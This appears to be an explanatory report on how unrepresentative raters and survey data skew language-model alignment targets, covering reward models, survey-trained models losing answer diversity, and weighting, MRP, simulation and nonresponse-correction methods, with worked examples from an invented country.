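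A group's influence depends on which replies are compared as well as on its share of the panel. Zhang and colleagues found that language models write mostly secular replies. Adding several weak secular replies to a comparison could make the best secular reply rank above a religious one, even if the panel matched the population.

Better sampling also can't help a group that cares strongly about something but is a minority in the population. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth 20 points to a low-income student and -1 point to everyone else. If 40% of users have low incomes but only 20% of raters do, the raters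 vote 80 to 20 against mentioning it. A representative panel would still vote 60 to 40 against, although mentioning the grant would benefit users by an average of 7.4 points.

Comparisons record which reply people prefer but not how much they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Raters can score each reply instead, but scores are a different measurement with their own problems. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both and found that they disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons by people. That figure includes cases where the scores tied but one reply won the direct comparison, so outright reversals were less common. Sometimes people gave the denser reply a higher score but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison.

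The effects of hidden context also appear in real preference data. In the ratings that Anthropic published in 2022, some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the dangerous answer higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings and 25% for one trained on both.

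They also built a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single score. The range widened when they mixed the two kinds of ratings, so a developer could use this method to detect disagreement among raters, but not disagreement between the raters and people who never joined the panel.

*PAFO* (2026) observes that a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences. Its method first trains such a model, then trains it further on a minority group's data to produce a specialised version. The developer must know which group each rater belongs to, and the method defines the majority as the group with the most data. In the invented survey, it would treat urban people as the majority and villagers, who are 60% of the country, as the minority that needs a specialised model.

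### What survey training did to real models

In September 2026 Ziaei tested how training on the WVS affects a model's accuracy and the variety of its answers. The model had to answer as a real respondent would, given about 60 words on the person's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others, community involvement and two broad measures of cultural values. Ziaei trained models on 15 questions and tested them on six others, using 10,000 answers from 12 countries.

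The most accurate model was a version of Tulu 3, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Ziaei trained it with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each pair contained the respondent's own answer, marked as preferred, and a different answer someone else had given, marked as rejected. Accuracy, the share of answers the model got exactly right, rose from 49.7% to 57.9%.

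That is an improvement, but a much simpler method does better. Always choosing each country's most common answer to a question would have been right 63.2% of the time, although this calculation uses the test answers. Choosing the most common answer across all the countries would have been right 52.6% of the time.

Ziaei also measured dispersion retention, the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. A value of 1 means that the model's answers are as spread out as people's. The survey-trained model scored 0.50 overall, but the losses differed greatly between countries. The last column of this table gives the score of an ideal model that always gave the average answer of people with the same description:

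| Country | Accuracy | Dispersion retention | Ideal model giving average answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Netherlands | 58.9% | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Great Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 | 0.35 |

Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model gives one answer per description, because people with the same description disagree. That can't explain the results for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, where the model ignored differences that the descriptions did contain. You can't detect this problem from accuracy, since the model was more accurate for Nigerians than for Britons even though it gave nearly all Nigerians the same answers. A high spread score isn't proof of success either. Britain's 0.87 is well above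 what the descriptions support, so the model may be exaggerating the differences between kinds of Britons.

Most of the loss happened before Ziaei used any survey data:

| Stage of training | Accuracy | Retention, all countries | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training to follow instructions | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
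| After training on general preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After training on the WVS | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The original model's answers varied more than people's, probably partly because of noise. Training it to follow instructions halved the spread and opened the gap between Western and other countries. Survey training then widened the gap, although it brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one. The gap isn't inevitable, since in Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller Chinese model, it was at most 0.08 before survey training, and one method of training on survey answers removed it.

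The formula for the penalised optimum suggests one reason for the loss. Ziaei used direct preference optimisation, which has the same optimum as training with a reward model, and set β to 0.05. On a yes-or-no question, with pairs made from a 52.4% majority, a model trained to the optimum would give the majority answer 87% of the time. Ziaei's training may not have got that far, but it would have moved the model in that direction.

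Greedy decoding, which Ziaei used in the main tests, explains little of this result. When answers were instead drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities, only 3.7% of them changed and retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51, because training had left the model with nearly all its probability on one answer to each question.

In one experiment with Qwen, rewarding popular answers raised accuracy from 38.4% to 47.5% but cut retention from 0.73 to 0.21. The reward for an answer depended on how many people in the relevant country had given it, much as in some of *ACE-Align*'s comparison models. This kind of reward doesn't teach the whole distribution, even though it is calculated from it, because the model gets the highest reward by always giving the most popular answer.

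The most extreme case was a question about whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, with answers from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The survey-trained Tulu model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. In the survey, the average was 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. GPT-4o, which Ziaei did not train on survey data, also answered 1 every time. Many developers would want a chatbot to give that answer when advising a user, but it is a poor prediction of what Kenyans say. The case also shows how training can make survey error irrelevant, since the Tulu model would have given the same answer if the Kenyan survey had been wrong by a full point.

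Ziaei recovered some of the lost variety by sending 5% of the questions to an untrained Qwen model. On data set aside for this test, overall retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and Nigeria's rose from 0.13 to 0.36. Some of the added variety may come from Qwen's mistakes rather than real disagreement among Nigerians. The study's main limitation is that it used six questions, and the models answered all of them in English. Two of the six also contributed to the cultural measures in the descriptions, which gave the models a hint about the answers, but leaving those two questions out didn't change the pattern.

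*Aligned but Flattened* found a similar loss of diversity between countries. The study trained six models on WVS answers from 14 countries and measured how often descriptions of people from different countries led to different answers. Human respondents scored 37.9 on this measure. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and less than 11 afterwards, and one version of Google's Gemma 2 fell to 0.5. Training also moved every model's answers closer to the human ones on average.

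The models moved towards majority answers. They chose the most common human answer about 40% of the time before training and 48 to 58% of the time after training on all 14 countries. The human respondents chose it 50% of the time. The number of different answers a model gave to a typical question fell from more than two to between 1.1 and 1.7, while people gave 3.6.

The trained models didn't always give the majority's answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of the human respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the trained models always answered "not very much". The researchers interpret this as choosing a safe middle option, but that is doubtful because "somewhat" was the majority's answer and would have been closer to people's answers on average. The training data may explain it better. They came from only 20 people per country, so chance alone would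 typically move the result on an evenly divided question by 11 percentage points.

An average improvement can also hide losses for particular groups. Training lowered a Qwen model's match with the human answers from 51.5 to 37.6 for one description of a Nigerian. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* trained Bielik, a Polish model, on the five groups whose answers the model reproduced worst, all older Americans. The model improved on all five, by 16.8% on average, but its five worst groups were then all older Chinese people. Because a model uses the same parameters for everyone, correcting its answers for one group can worsen them for another.

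Ziaei's experiments and *Aligned but Flattened* both treat WVS answers as the truth, so neither could detect the survey's errors. In the invented country, a model that always says divorce can be justified would appear to match 52.4% of the population but would actually match only 47.6%. Dispersion retention wouldn't reveal the error, because a yes-or-no question has the same standard deviation whether 52.4% or 47.6% of people say yes. A model that reproduced the wrong majority would still get a perfect score of 1. Testing on respondents the model hasn't seen wouldn't reveal the error either, because they come from the same skewed sample.

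### Changing who gives the feedback

Experiments that vary the raters show more directly how much the choice of people matters. Kirk and colleagues used the British and American samples in PRISM to simulate a small group choosing one chatbot for everybody. They drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random, found the model that each group rated highest, and calculated how much the whole sample liked it. They also drew groups of 100 consisting only of men, only of white people, or only of people aged 45 and over.

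Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less, as one would expect from sampling error. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to make worse choices for everyone else. In the American sample, all-male groups chose models that suited the other participants less well than those chosen by mixed groups. All-white groups did slightly better than mixed groups for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that excluding minorities improved the result.

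When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random, they preferred it 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but more often than not they preferred one of the others. No sampling method can fix this if everyone has to use the same model.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained new models on feedback from different groups, rather than choosing between finished ones as in Kirk and colleagues' simulation. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific to rate replies to prompts related to gender. Men rated the replies as less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and so did Black participants compared with white participants.

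The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models separately on each group's ratings, using equal amounts of data. Replies from models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than replies from models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were about 5 points higher with training on liberal participants' ratings than on conservative participants', and about 5 points higher with training on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'. GPT-4o mini scored the replies, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

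How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than the raters' gender. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points compared with the untrained models, taking a majority vote reduced it by 16, and keeping only the replies on which all the raters agreed reduced it by 4. Averaging the ratings reduced toxicity by 23 points, even though it leaves one label per reply, as voting does, so having more training data could explain only a small part of the advantage of keeping every rating. A majority vote discards how strongly the minority objected, and that information seems to have been useful.

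Ali and colleagues found no sign that a group's influence spread from one quality to another. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware than models trained on men's. This is weak evidence against the idea that a skewed panel biases a model across many qualities. Toxicity training as a whole improved emotional awareness almost as much as training for emotional awareness did, so training on one quality did affect the other, but the difference between the groups may have been too small to detect in a second quality.

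These experiments compare extremes, such as a panel of women with a panel of men. If the effect is proportional, a panel that is 60% women instead of 50% would change toxicity by only about a third of a point, so a modest gender imbalance would hardly matter for this purpose. The difference between people who join online panels and people who don't could be much larger, but Ali and colleagues couldn't measure it because all their raters came from Prolific.

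## Can weighting or modelling repair a biased target?

When a panel reaches too few people of some kind, a developer can give more influence to the ones it did reach. The simplest way is post-stratification. An analyst sorts respondents into groups, looks up each group's share of the population in a census, and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

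In the invented country, rural people are 60% of adults but 40% of the 1,200 respondents, so each rural answer gets a weight of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each urban answer gets 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The weighted sample has the same mix of town and country as the population:

weighted support = 0.6 × 38% + 0.4 × 62% = 47.6%

That is the true figure, so the 4.8-point error has gone. The price is some precision, because the result now depends more on the 480 rural respondents. A standard approximation is

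effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights = 1,200² / 1,400 = 1,029

Weighting raises the standard error from 1.44 to about 1.56 points. This increase is well worth accepting, because the bias had made the 1,200 interviews only as accurate as 99 random ones. The standard error rises much more when a group is scarce in the sample. If only 60 of the respondents were rural, each would need a weight of 12, and the effective sample size would fall to 163.

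The correction worked because the rural people who responded think like the ones who didn't. Suppose instead that the survey reached mainly the more liberal villagers, 50% of whom say that divorce can be justified, while the true rural figure is still 38%:

| Support among rural respondents | Unweighted estimate | Error | Weighted estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38%, as in the whole countryside | 52.4% | 4.8 points | 47.6% | none |
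| 50% | 57.2% | 9.6 points | 54.8% | 7.2 points |

Weighting gives villagers their proper share of the total but can't change what the villagers in the sample said. Those villagers are 12 points more liberal than villagers overall and make up 60% of the weighted sample, which leaves an error of 7.2 points in the weighted estimate.

The assumption that failed is that answers are "missing at random". As *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) explains, this allows the chance of responding to depend on traits the analyst has recorded, such as living in a village, but not on the missing answer itself once those traits are taken into account. The analyst can't check this from the survey, because the recorded rural support is 50% whether the true figure is 50% or 38%.

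Weighting can even make an estimate worse. Suppose the survey had reached typical villagers but unusually conservative city dwellers, with 50% support instead of 62%. The unweighted estimate would be 45.2%, only 2.4 points too low, because the excess of city dwellers would partly offset their conservatism. Weighting would correct only the excess, so the estimate would fall to 42.8% and the error would double to 4.8 points.

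The analyst also has to weight to the right population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed AI users, who are younger and better educated than other adults, and weighted them to an estimate of the AI-using population. Weighting them to the census would have added bias. If 60% of chatbot users in the invented country live in cities, the unweighted sample already suits a target that describes users, and the weights of 1.5 and 0.67 would bias it.

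### Raking and multilevel models

Analysts usually need to correct several traits at once. Dividing people by sex, six age groups, four levels of education, five regions and rural or urban residence gives 480 groups. With 1,200 respondents, each group would have an average of 2.5 people, and many would be empty. Raking avoids this problem by weighting the sample to match the population on one trait at a time and cycling through the traits repeatedly.

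Suppose the respondents are 480 urban women, 240 urban men, 120 rural women and 360 rural men, and that women are half of the adults in both town and country. The sample has the right number of women overall, but correcting for place upsets this:

| Step | Urban | Rural | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sample | 720 | 480 | 600 | 600 |
| Match place | 480 | 720 | 500 | 700 |
| Match sex | 521 | 679 | 600 | 600 |
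| Match place again | 480 | 720 | 583 | 617 |
| Match sex again | 487 | 713 | 600 | 600 |
| After many rounds | 480 | 720 | 600 | 600 |

The final weights are 0.75 for urban women, 0.5 for urban men, 2 for rural women and 1.33 for rural men. They correct the totals for sex and for urban or rural residence, but not for the combinations of the two. The weighted sample has 240 rural women and 480 rural men. If 28% of rural women and 48% of rural men say that divorce can be justified, raking puts rural support at 41.3% instead of 38%, which makes the national figure 2 points too high.

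Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, keeps the small groups and uses a model to steady their estimates. The analyst first fits a regression that predicts answers from traits such as age, education and region. The model then combines each group's own answers with that prediction. In simplified form,

group estimate = n/(n + k) × group's own average + k/(n + k) × prediction from traits

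Here n is the number of interviews in the group, and k is the variance of answers within groups divided by the variance between groups that the traits don't explain. If groups typically differ from their predictions by 10 points, k is about 24 for a yes-or-no question. If none of six elderly women in one region say yes, but the model predicts 35% from similar women elsewhere, the estimate is 0.2 × 0% + 0.8 × 35%, or 28%. If there were 96 such women and none said yes, it would be 7%. Finally, the analyst multiplies every group's estimate by the group's share of the population and adds up the results.

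MRP makes better use of sparse data than raking, but it still assumes that respondents in each group resemble the nonrespondents in that group. If a group has no interviews, its estimate is purely a prediction. For example, the WVS left out Myanmar's Chin state, so any estimate for it would rest entirely on interviews in other states.

### Copying the ratings of scarce raters

Training programs can use the same weights. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version called Population-Aligned Instance Replication. It adds a second copy of a rating to the training file instead of giving the rating a weight of 2.

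They started with 3,000 English-language tweets and 12 real judgements of each, saying whether it was offensive and whether it was hate speech. From these they simulated a population with equal numbers of two kinds of people. Type A people were less likely than the real raters to call a tweet offensive, and type B people were more likely, by the same margin. The margin ran from 5 to 30 percentage points. For each margin, they built four training sets:

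| Training set | Type A ratings per tweet | Type B ratings per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| First unbalanced set | 6 | 3 |
| Second unbalanced set | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, plus a copy of each |

The adjusted set comes from the first unbalanced set. Type A makes up half the population but two-thirds of the ratings in that unbalanced set, so its ratings get a weight of 0.75 and type B ratings get 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so every type B rating appears twice in the adjusted set. The copies add no information. By the formula for effective sample size, the 12 ratings per tweet in the adjusted set are worth 8 independent ones.

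Eckman and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa, five times on each set and tested it on 500 other tweets. They measured calibration, the average gap between the probability the model gave to "offensive" and the share of raters who had called the tweet offensive. Training on either unbalanced set widened this gap, and the gap grew as the two types of people differed more. Training on the adjusted set gave almost as good calibration as training on the representative set at every margin.

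The models' F1 scores, a common measure of accuracy, hardly differed between the four sets, because most errors in the shares don't change a tweet's label. The first unbalanced set understates the share of people who find a tweet offensive by up to about 10 points. With a gap that large, a tweet that offends 70% of the population appears to offend 60%, but the correct label is "offensive" either way, so the model's F1 score doesn't fall. Only tweets with a true share between 50% and 60% get the wrong label. A developer who checks accuracy alone would conclude that the mix of raters doesn't matter, even though the model has the wrong share on nearly every tweet, which is the more important error when an alignment target consists of shares.

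Results for hate speech, a label on about 17% of the ratings, were unstable, and copying brought no improvement. At margins from 10 to 20 points, the representative set gave worse calibration than the others. The simulation is probably part of the reason. If none of the real raters thought a tweet was hateful, the rate at which type A people labelled it hateful couldn't fall below zero, but the rate for type B people still rose by the full margin. A balanced mix of the two therefore overstated hate speech, and leaving out type B ratings reduced the overstatement. On tweets that divided the raters fairly evenly, where this can't happen, the adjustment seemed to help with hate speech too.

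The simulation shows that copying works when the weighting trait explains who is missing. It can't show how often this condition holds, because raters differed only in type and the researchers knew everyone's type. Real developers would have to find out which traits affect both people's willingness to rate and the ratings they give, then get accurate information about those traits from raters and the population. Eckman and colleagues warn that raters sometimes misreport their characteristics.

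A developer who uses weights in training also needs them in testing. In an experiment with health data, *Survey-aware Machine Learning* found almost no difference between weighted and unweighted training when it scored the models on the raw sample. When the scores were weighted to the population, weighted training performed slightly better, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The paper advises anyone who can make only one change to weight the evaluation.

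### How weights perform in real surveys

Many surveys have no weights. A review of 1,721 national surveys, cited by Jabkowski and colleagues, found weights in 1,035 of them. For 260 of these, the documentation didn't make clear what the weights corrected. Some were design weights, which allow for unequal chances of selection. If interviewers choose one adult per household, for instance, someone who lives alone is twice as likely to be chosen as someone in a couple. Design weights don't correct for refusals, so a developer who applies a survey's weights without reading the documentation may not be correcting for nonresponse.

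Early WVS weights combined several corrections in one number. According to IHSN, the weight reduced the influence of young people in Western surveys that had deliberately over-sampled them, and it gave populous countries more influence in pooled analyses. In China, India and Nigeria, it also gave less educated respondents extra weight, partly to make up for missing villagers. That correction works only if less educated city dwellers have similar values to the villagers they represent.

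The best test of weighting on value questions is Glas and Kostenko's Arab comparison. Matching the samples on 48 combinations of traits changed the gap between them by less than one point in 44 of 63 cases. Demographic weights weren't enough, as was also true in the Census Bureau's vaccination survey.

Some AI researchers have survey weights but choose not to apply them to their targets. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) trains models on Pew polls and uses the weights only to drop questions that too many people refused to answer. It accurately describes its unweighted targets as the answers of the panel, not of the American population. Unweighted targets are reasonable for a study of training methods, but a developer who reused them for a product would have to apply the weights.

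### Filling the gaps with simulated respondents

A language model can generate answers for people the survey missed. In the invented country, a developer could train a model on the 1,200 interviews and use it to simulate 600 more villagers, which would bring the rural share to 60%. But if the villagers who responded were the liberal ones, the model would reproduce their 50% yes rate in the simulated answers. The estimate would be 54.8%, the same as with weighting. Because the file would now have 1,800 rows, a careless analyst would report a margin of error of 2.3 points instead of 2.8, even though the estimate is 7.2 points wrong.

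A model might do better if its earlier training had included information about villagers. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this on three American survey questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They report that simulation alone gave a bias of 24 to 86%, but the 24% comes from a baseline that used no language model. The four methods that did use one averaged between 35% and 86%. Bias here is the error in the average answer relative to its true value. On diet, models given only people's demographic traits missed the true average of 1,766 calories a day by about 1,550. On living standards, random answers came within 2.3% of the truth, while the four methods were off by 34 to 50%.

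Simulated people are also too predictable. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found that personal descriptions explained 19% of the variation in people's answers to a European survey, but about 70% of the variation in the answers of two models playing the same people. Applying the survey's weights to the simulated answers made almost no difference. The paper also argues against this weighting in principle, because the weights correct for the kinds of people who didn't respond, and a model's errors need not follow the same pattern.

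In June 2026 the polling company Verasight tested a method close to MRP that added a language model. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, drew 1,000 people from census records and predicted each person's politics using multilevel models built on 15,000 real interviews. They then had GPT-5.4 estimate how each person would answer 16 questions, and raked the results to match the population. The average error was 6.6 points. The error was about 2 points for approval of Donald Trump, which pollsters measure constantly, and 12.8 for awareness of recent events in Venezuela. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

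Verasight sells interviews with humans, so it has a commercial interest in this result, and it used its own panel as the benchmark. But the pattern is what we would expect if the error lies in the model rather than the sample. This is a problem for alignment targets because developers most need help with questions that nobody has polled. The financial case is also weak, since the 15,000 interviews would cost $65,000 to $70,000, or about $4.50 each.

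Filling in single skipped questions is an easier task, since the person's other answers are available. Holtdirk and colleagues deleted half the answers to 140 Pew questions and compared language models with multiple imputation. This standard method fills each gap several times with plausible values, so that the final margin of error reflects the uncertainty. They then estimated how each opinion was related to political ideology and checked how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true value:

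| Method | Answers missing by pure chance | Missing because of ideology | Missing because of the answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple imputation | 96% | 95% | 88% |
| Language model shown 100 similar respondents | 91% | 88% | 88% |
| Same model shown none | 76% | 65% | 78% |

The language model came close but used 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power. A method's accuracy on individual answers poorly predicted how well it did here, because always guessing the most likely answer understates disagreement. Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried training models to fill in German voters' choices from skewed samples, such as students. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) recommends reporting errors separately for the groups most likely to have missing answers, since a good average can hide them.

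### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Simulated answers become much more useful when a developer also has real answers from some of the same people. The method is called rectification:

estimate = λ × average simulated answer + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer)

The first average covers everyone the model simulated, and the second covers only the people who gave real answers. Suppose λ is 1 and the model predicts that 60% of the population would say yes. Among 100 people with real answers, the model predicted that 58% would say yes, but 46% did. The correction is −12 points and the estimate is 48%.

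With 100 real answers, and λ chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, Krsteski and colleagues cut the average bias of the four methods to between 3% and 5%. The improvement came mainly from the human answers. The simulations got little weight, with λ averaging 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. On one question, the best method made 100 people as informative as 114, but average gains were 7% or less. Setting λ to 1, which gives the simulations full weight, produced less precise estimates than using the 100 people alone.

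For diet, rectification reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Rectification also corrects only the final estimate and leaves the simulated answers as biased as before, so a developer can't use them as training examples.

More importantly, the truth in these tests was the average among the survey's own respondents. In the invented country, rectification would pull a model's estimate toward 52.4%, the figure among respondents. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, explain that correcting for nonresponse as well requires a complete list of everyone invited, a record of who responded, and the respondents' answers. Their estimator combines a model of who responds with a model of what people answer, and its bias stays small if either model is right. But when they made whether people responded depend on the missing answer,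 the 95% confidence intervals contained the truth no more than 0.2% of the time. The operator of an opt-in panel could list the members it invited, but not the people who never joined.

The real answers used for correction must also be new to the model. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 74 people from a South Korean survey about Covid-19 misinformation both to train a model and to correct its estimates. A model trained this way can memorise the 74 answers, so its predictions for those people look perfect and the correction shrinks to almost nothing. One trained model rated false claims at 1.57 on a four-point accuracy scale, where people averaged 2.04, and the correction moved its estimate only to 1.58. Correcting an untrained model with the same 74 people's answers moved its estimate from 1.77 to 2.12.

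Training on simulated answers takes this circularity further. Suppose a developer trains each new model on the previous one's answers, and each round squares the odds of the more common answer, as happens with a β of 0.5 when the starting model favours neither answer. The survey's 52.4% becomes 54.8% after one round, 59.5% after two and 68.3% after three, and no later round includes answers from villagers that could correct the drift. Ziaei measured a loss of spread after a single round of survey training, which makes some drift of this kind plausible.

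### Going back to the people who didn't answer

New interviews can correct errors that weighting can't. In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau proposed drawing a random sample of the people who hadn't responded and making a much greater effort to reach them, for example by sending interviewers to their homes. The estimate is then

support = response rate × respondents' support + nonresponse rate × support in the follow-up

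To get 1,200 interviews in the invented country, the organisation approached 4,000 people. In the version with liberal rural respondents, 57.2% of those who answered say yes, compared with 43.5% of the 2,800 who didn't. Following up 200 of the 2,800 would give, on average,

0.3 × 57.2% + 0.7 × 43.5% = 47.6%

The standard error is about 2.5 points, because 200 people represent 70% of the country. That is still far smaller than the 7.2-point error that remained after weighting, and the analyst doesn't need to know which trait caused the problem. Reaching nearly all of the 200 is hard, though. If only half take part, and they differ by 10 points from the half who don't, an error of 3.5 points remains. A follow-up also can't reach people who were missing from the sampling frame.

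For an opt-in panel, which has no proper frame, the equivalent is a small probability sample of a few hundred adults. The developer would select them at random from addresses, pay them properly and lend them a device if necessary. They would judge some of the same replies as the panel. With 500 people, the developer could detect a panel bias of about 5 points on an evenly divided comparison, and could treat the panel's ratings as predictions to correct, as rectification treats a model's ratings. Random selection doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the Indian telephone survey's 14-point error shows. In the United States, Morris and colleagues put the response rate to pollsters' calls and texts at 0.5 to 2%, so most of the budget would have to go on persuading people to take part.

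If a second independent survey already exists, comparing the two is a cheaper check. A large gap, like those between the Arab surveys on trust in the police and gender equality, is a reason not to rely on either survey alone. A developer could train one model on each survey and see whether users would notice the difference. Two surveys by the same company, as in Algeria, are a weaker check because they may contain the same mistakes.

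### Reporting a range

When nobody can collect more data, the target can honestly be stated only as a range. A range that allows for every possible answer from the missing people is usually too wide to use.

An analyst can narrow it by assuming that, within each group, respondents and nonrespondents differ by no more than d points:

range = weighted estimate ± nonresponse rate × d

In the version of the invented country where weighting gives 54.8%, the result depends heavily on d:

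| Largest difference allowed (d) | Range for support | Contains the true 47.6%? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 51.3% to 58.3% | No |
| 10 points | 47.8% to 61.8% | No |
| 15 points | 44.3% to 65.3% | Yes |
| No limit | 17% to 87% | Yes |

Rural respondents and nonrespondents differ by 15 points, so the limits below 15 are too low. A range is only as trustworthy as its d, but others can see and dispute the chosen value, whereas post-stratification implicitly sets d to zero. A follow-up study in one country would give some evidence for choosing d in similar countries.

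*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) calculates that the wrong demographic mix in a set of simulated people could bias a result by at most 1.81 points, about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people. This bound covers only the demographic mix and would hold even if every simulated answer were wrong, so a developer should report what a bound leaves out along with its size.

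A developer can train on a range directly by penalising the model only when its probability falls outside the range. If the range lies entirely above 50%, the majority's view is clear enough to teach. If it runs from 44% to 65%, the survey gives no reason to train the model toward either answer. Inside that range, the model will keep whatever lean it had from earlier training, so the developer must decide on other grounds whether that lean is acceptable.
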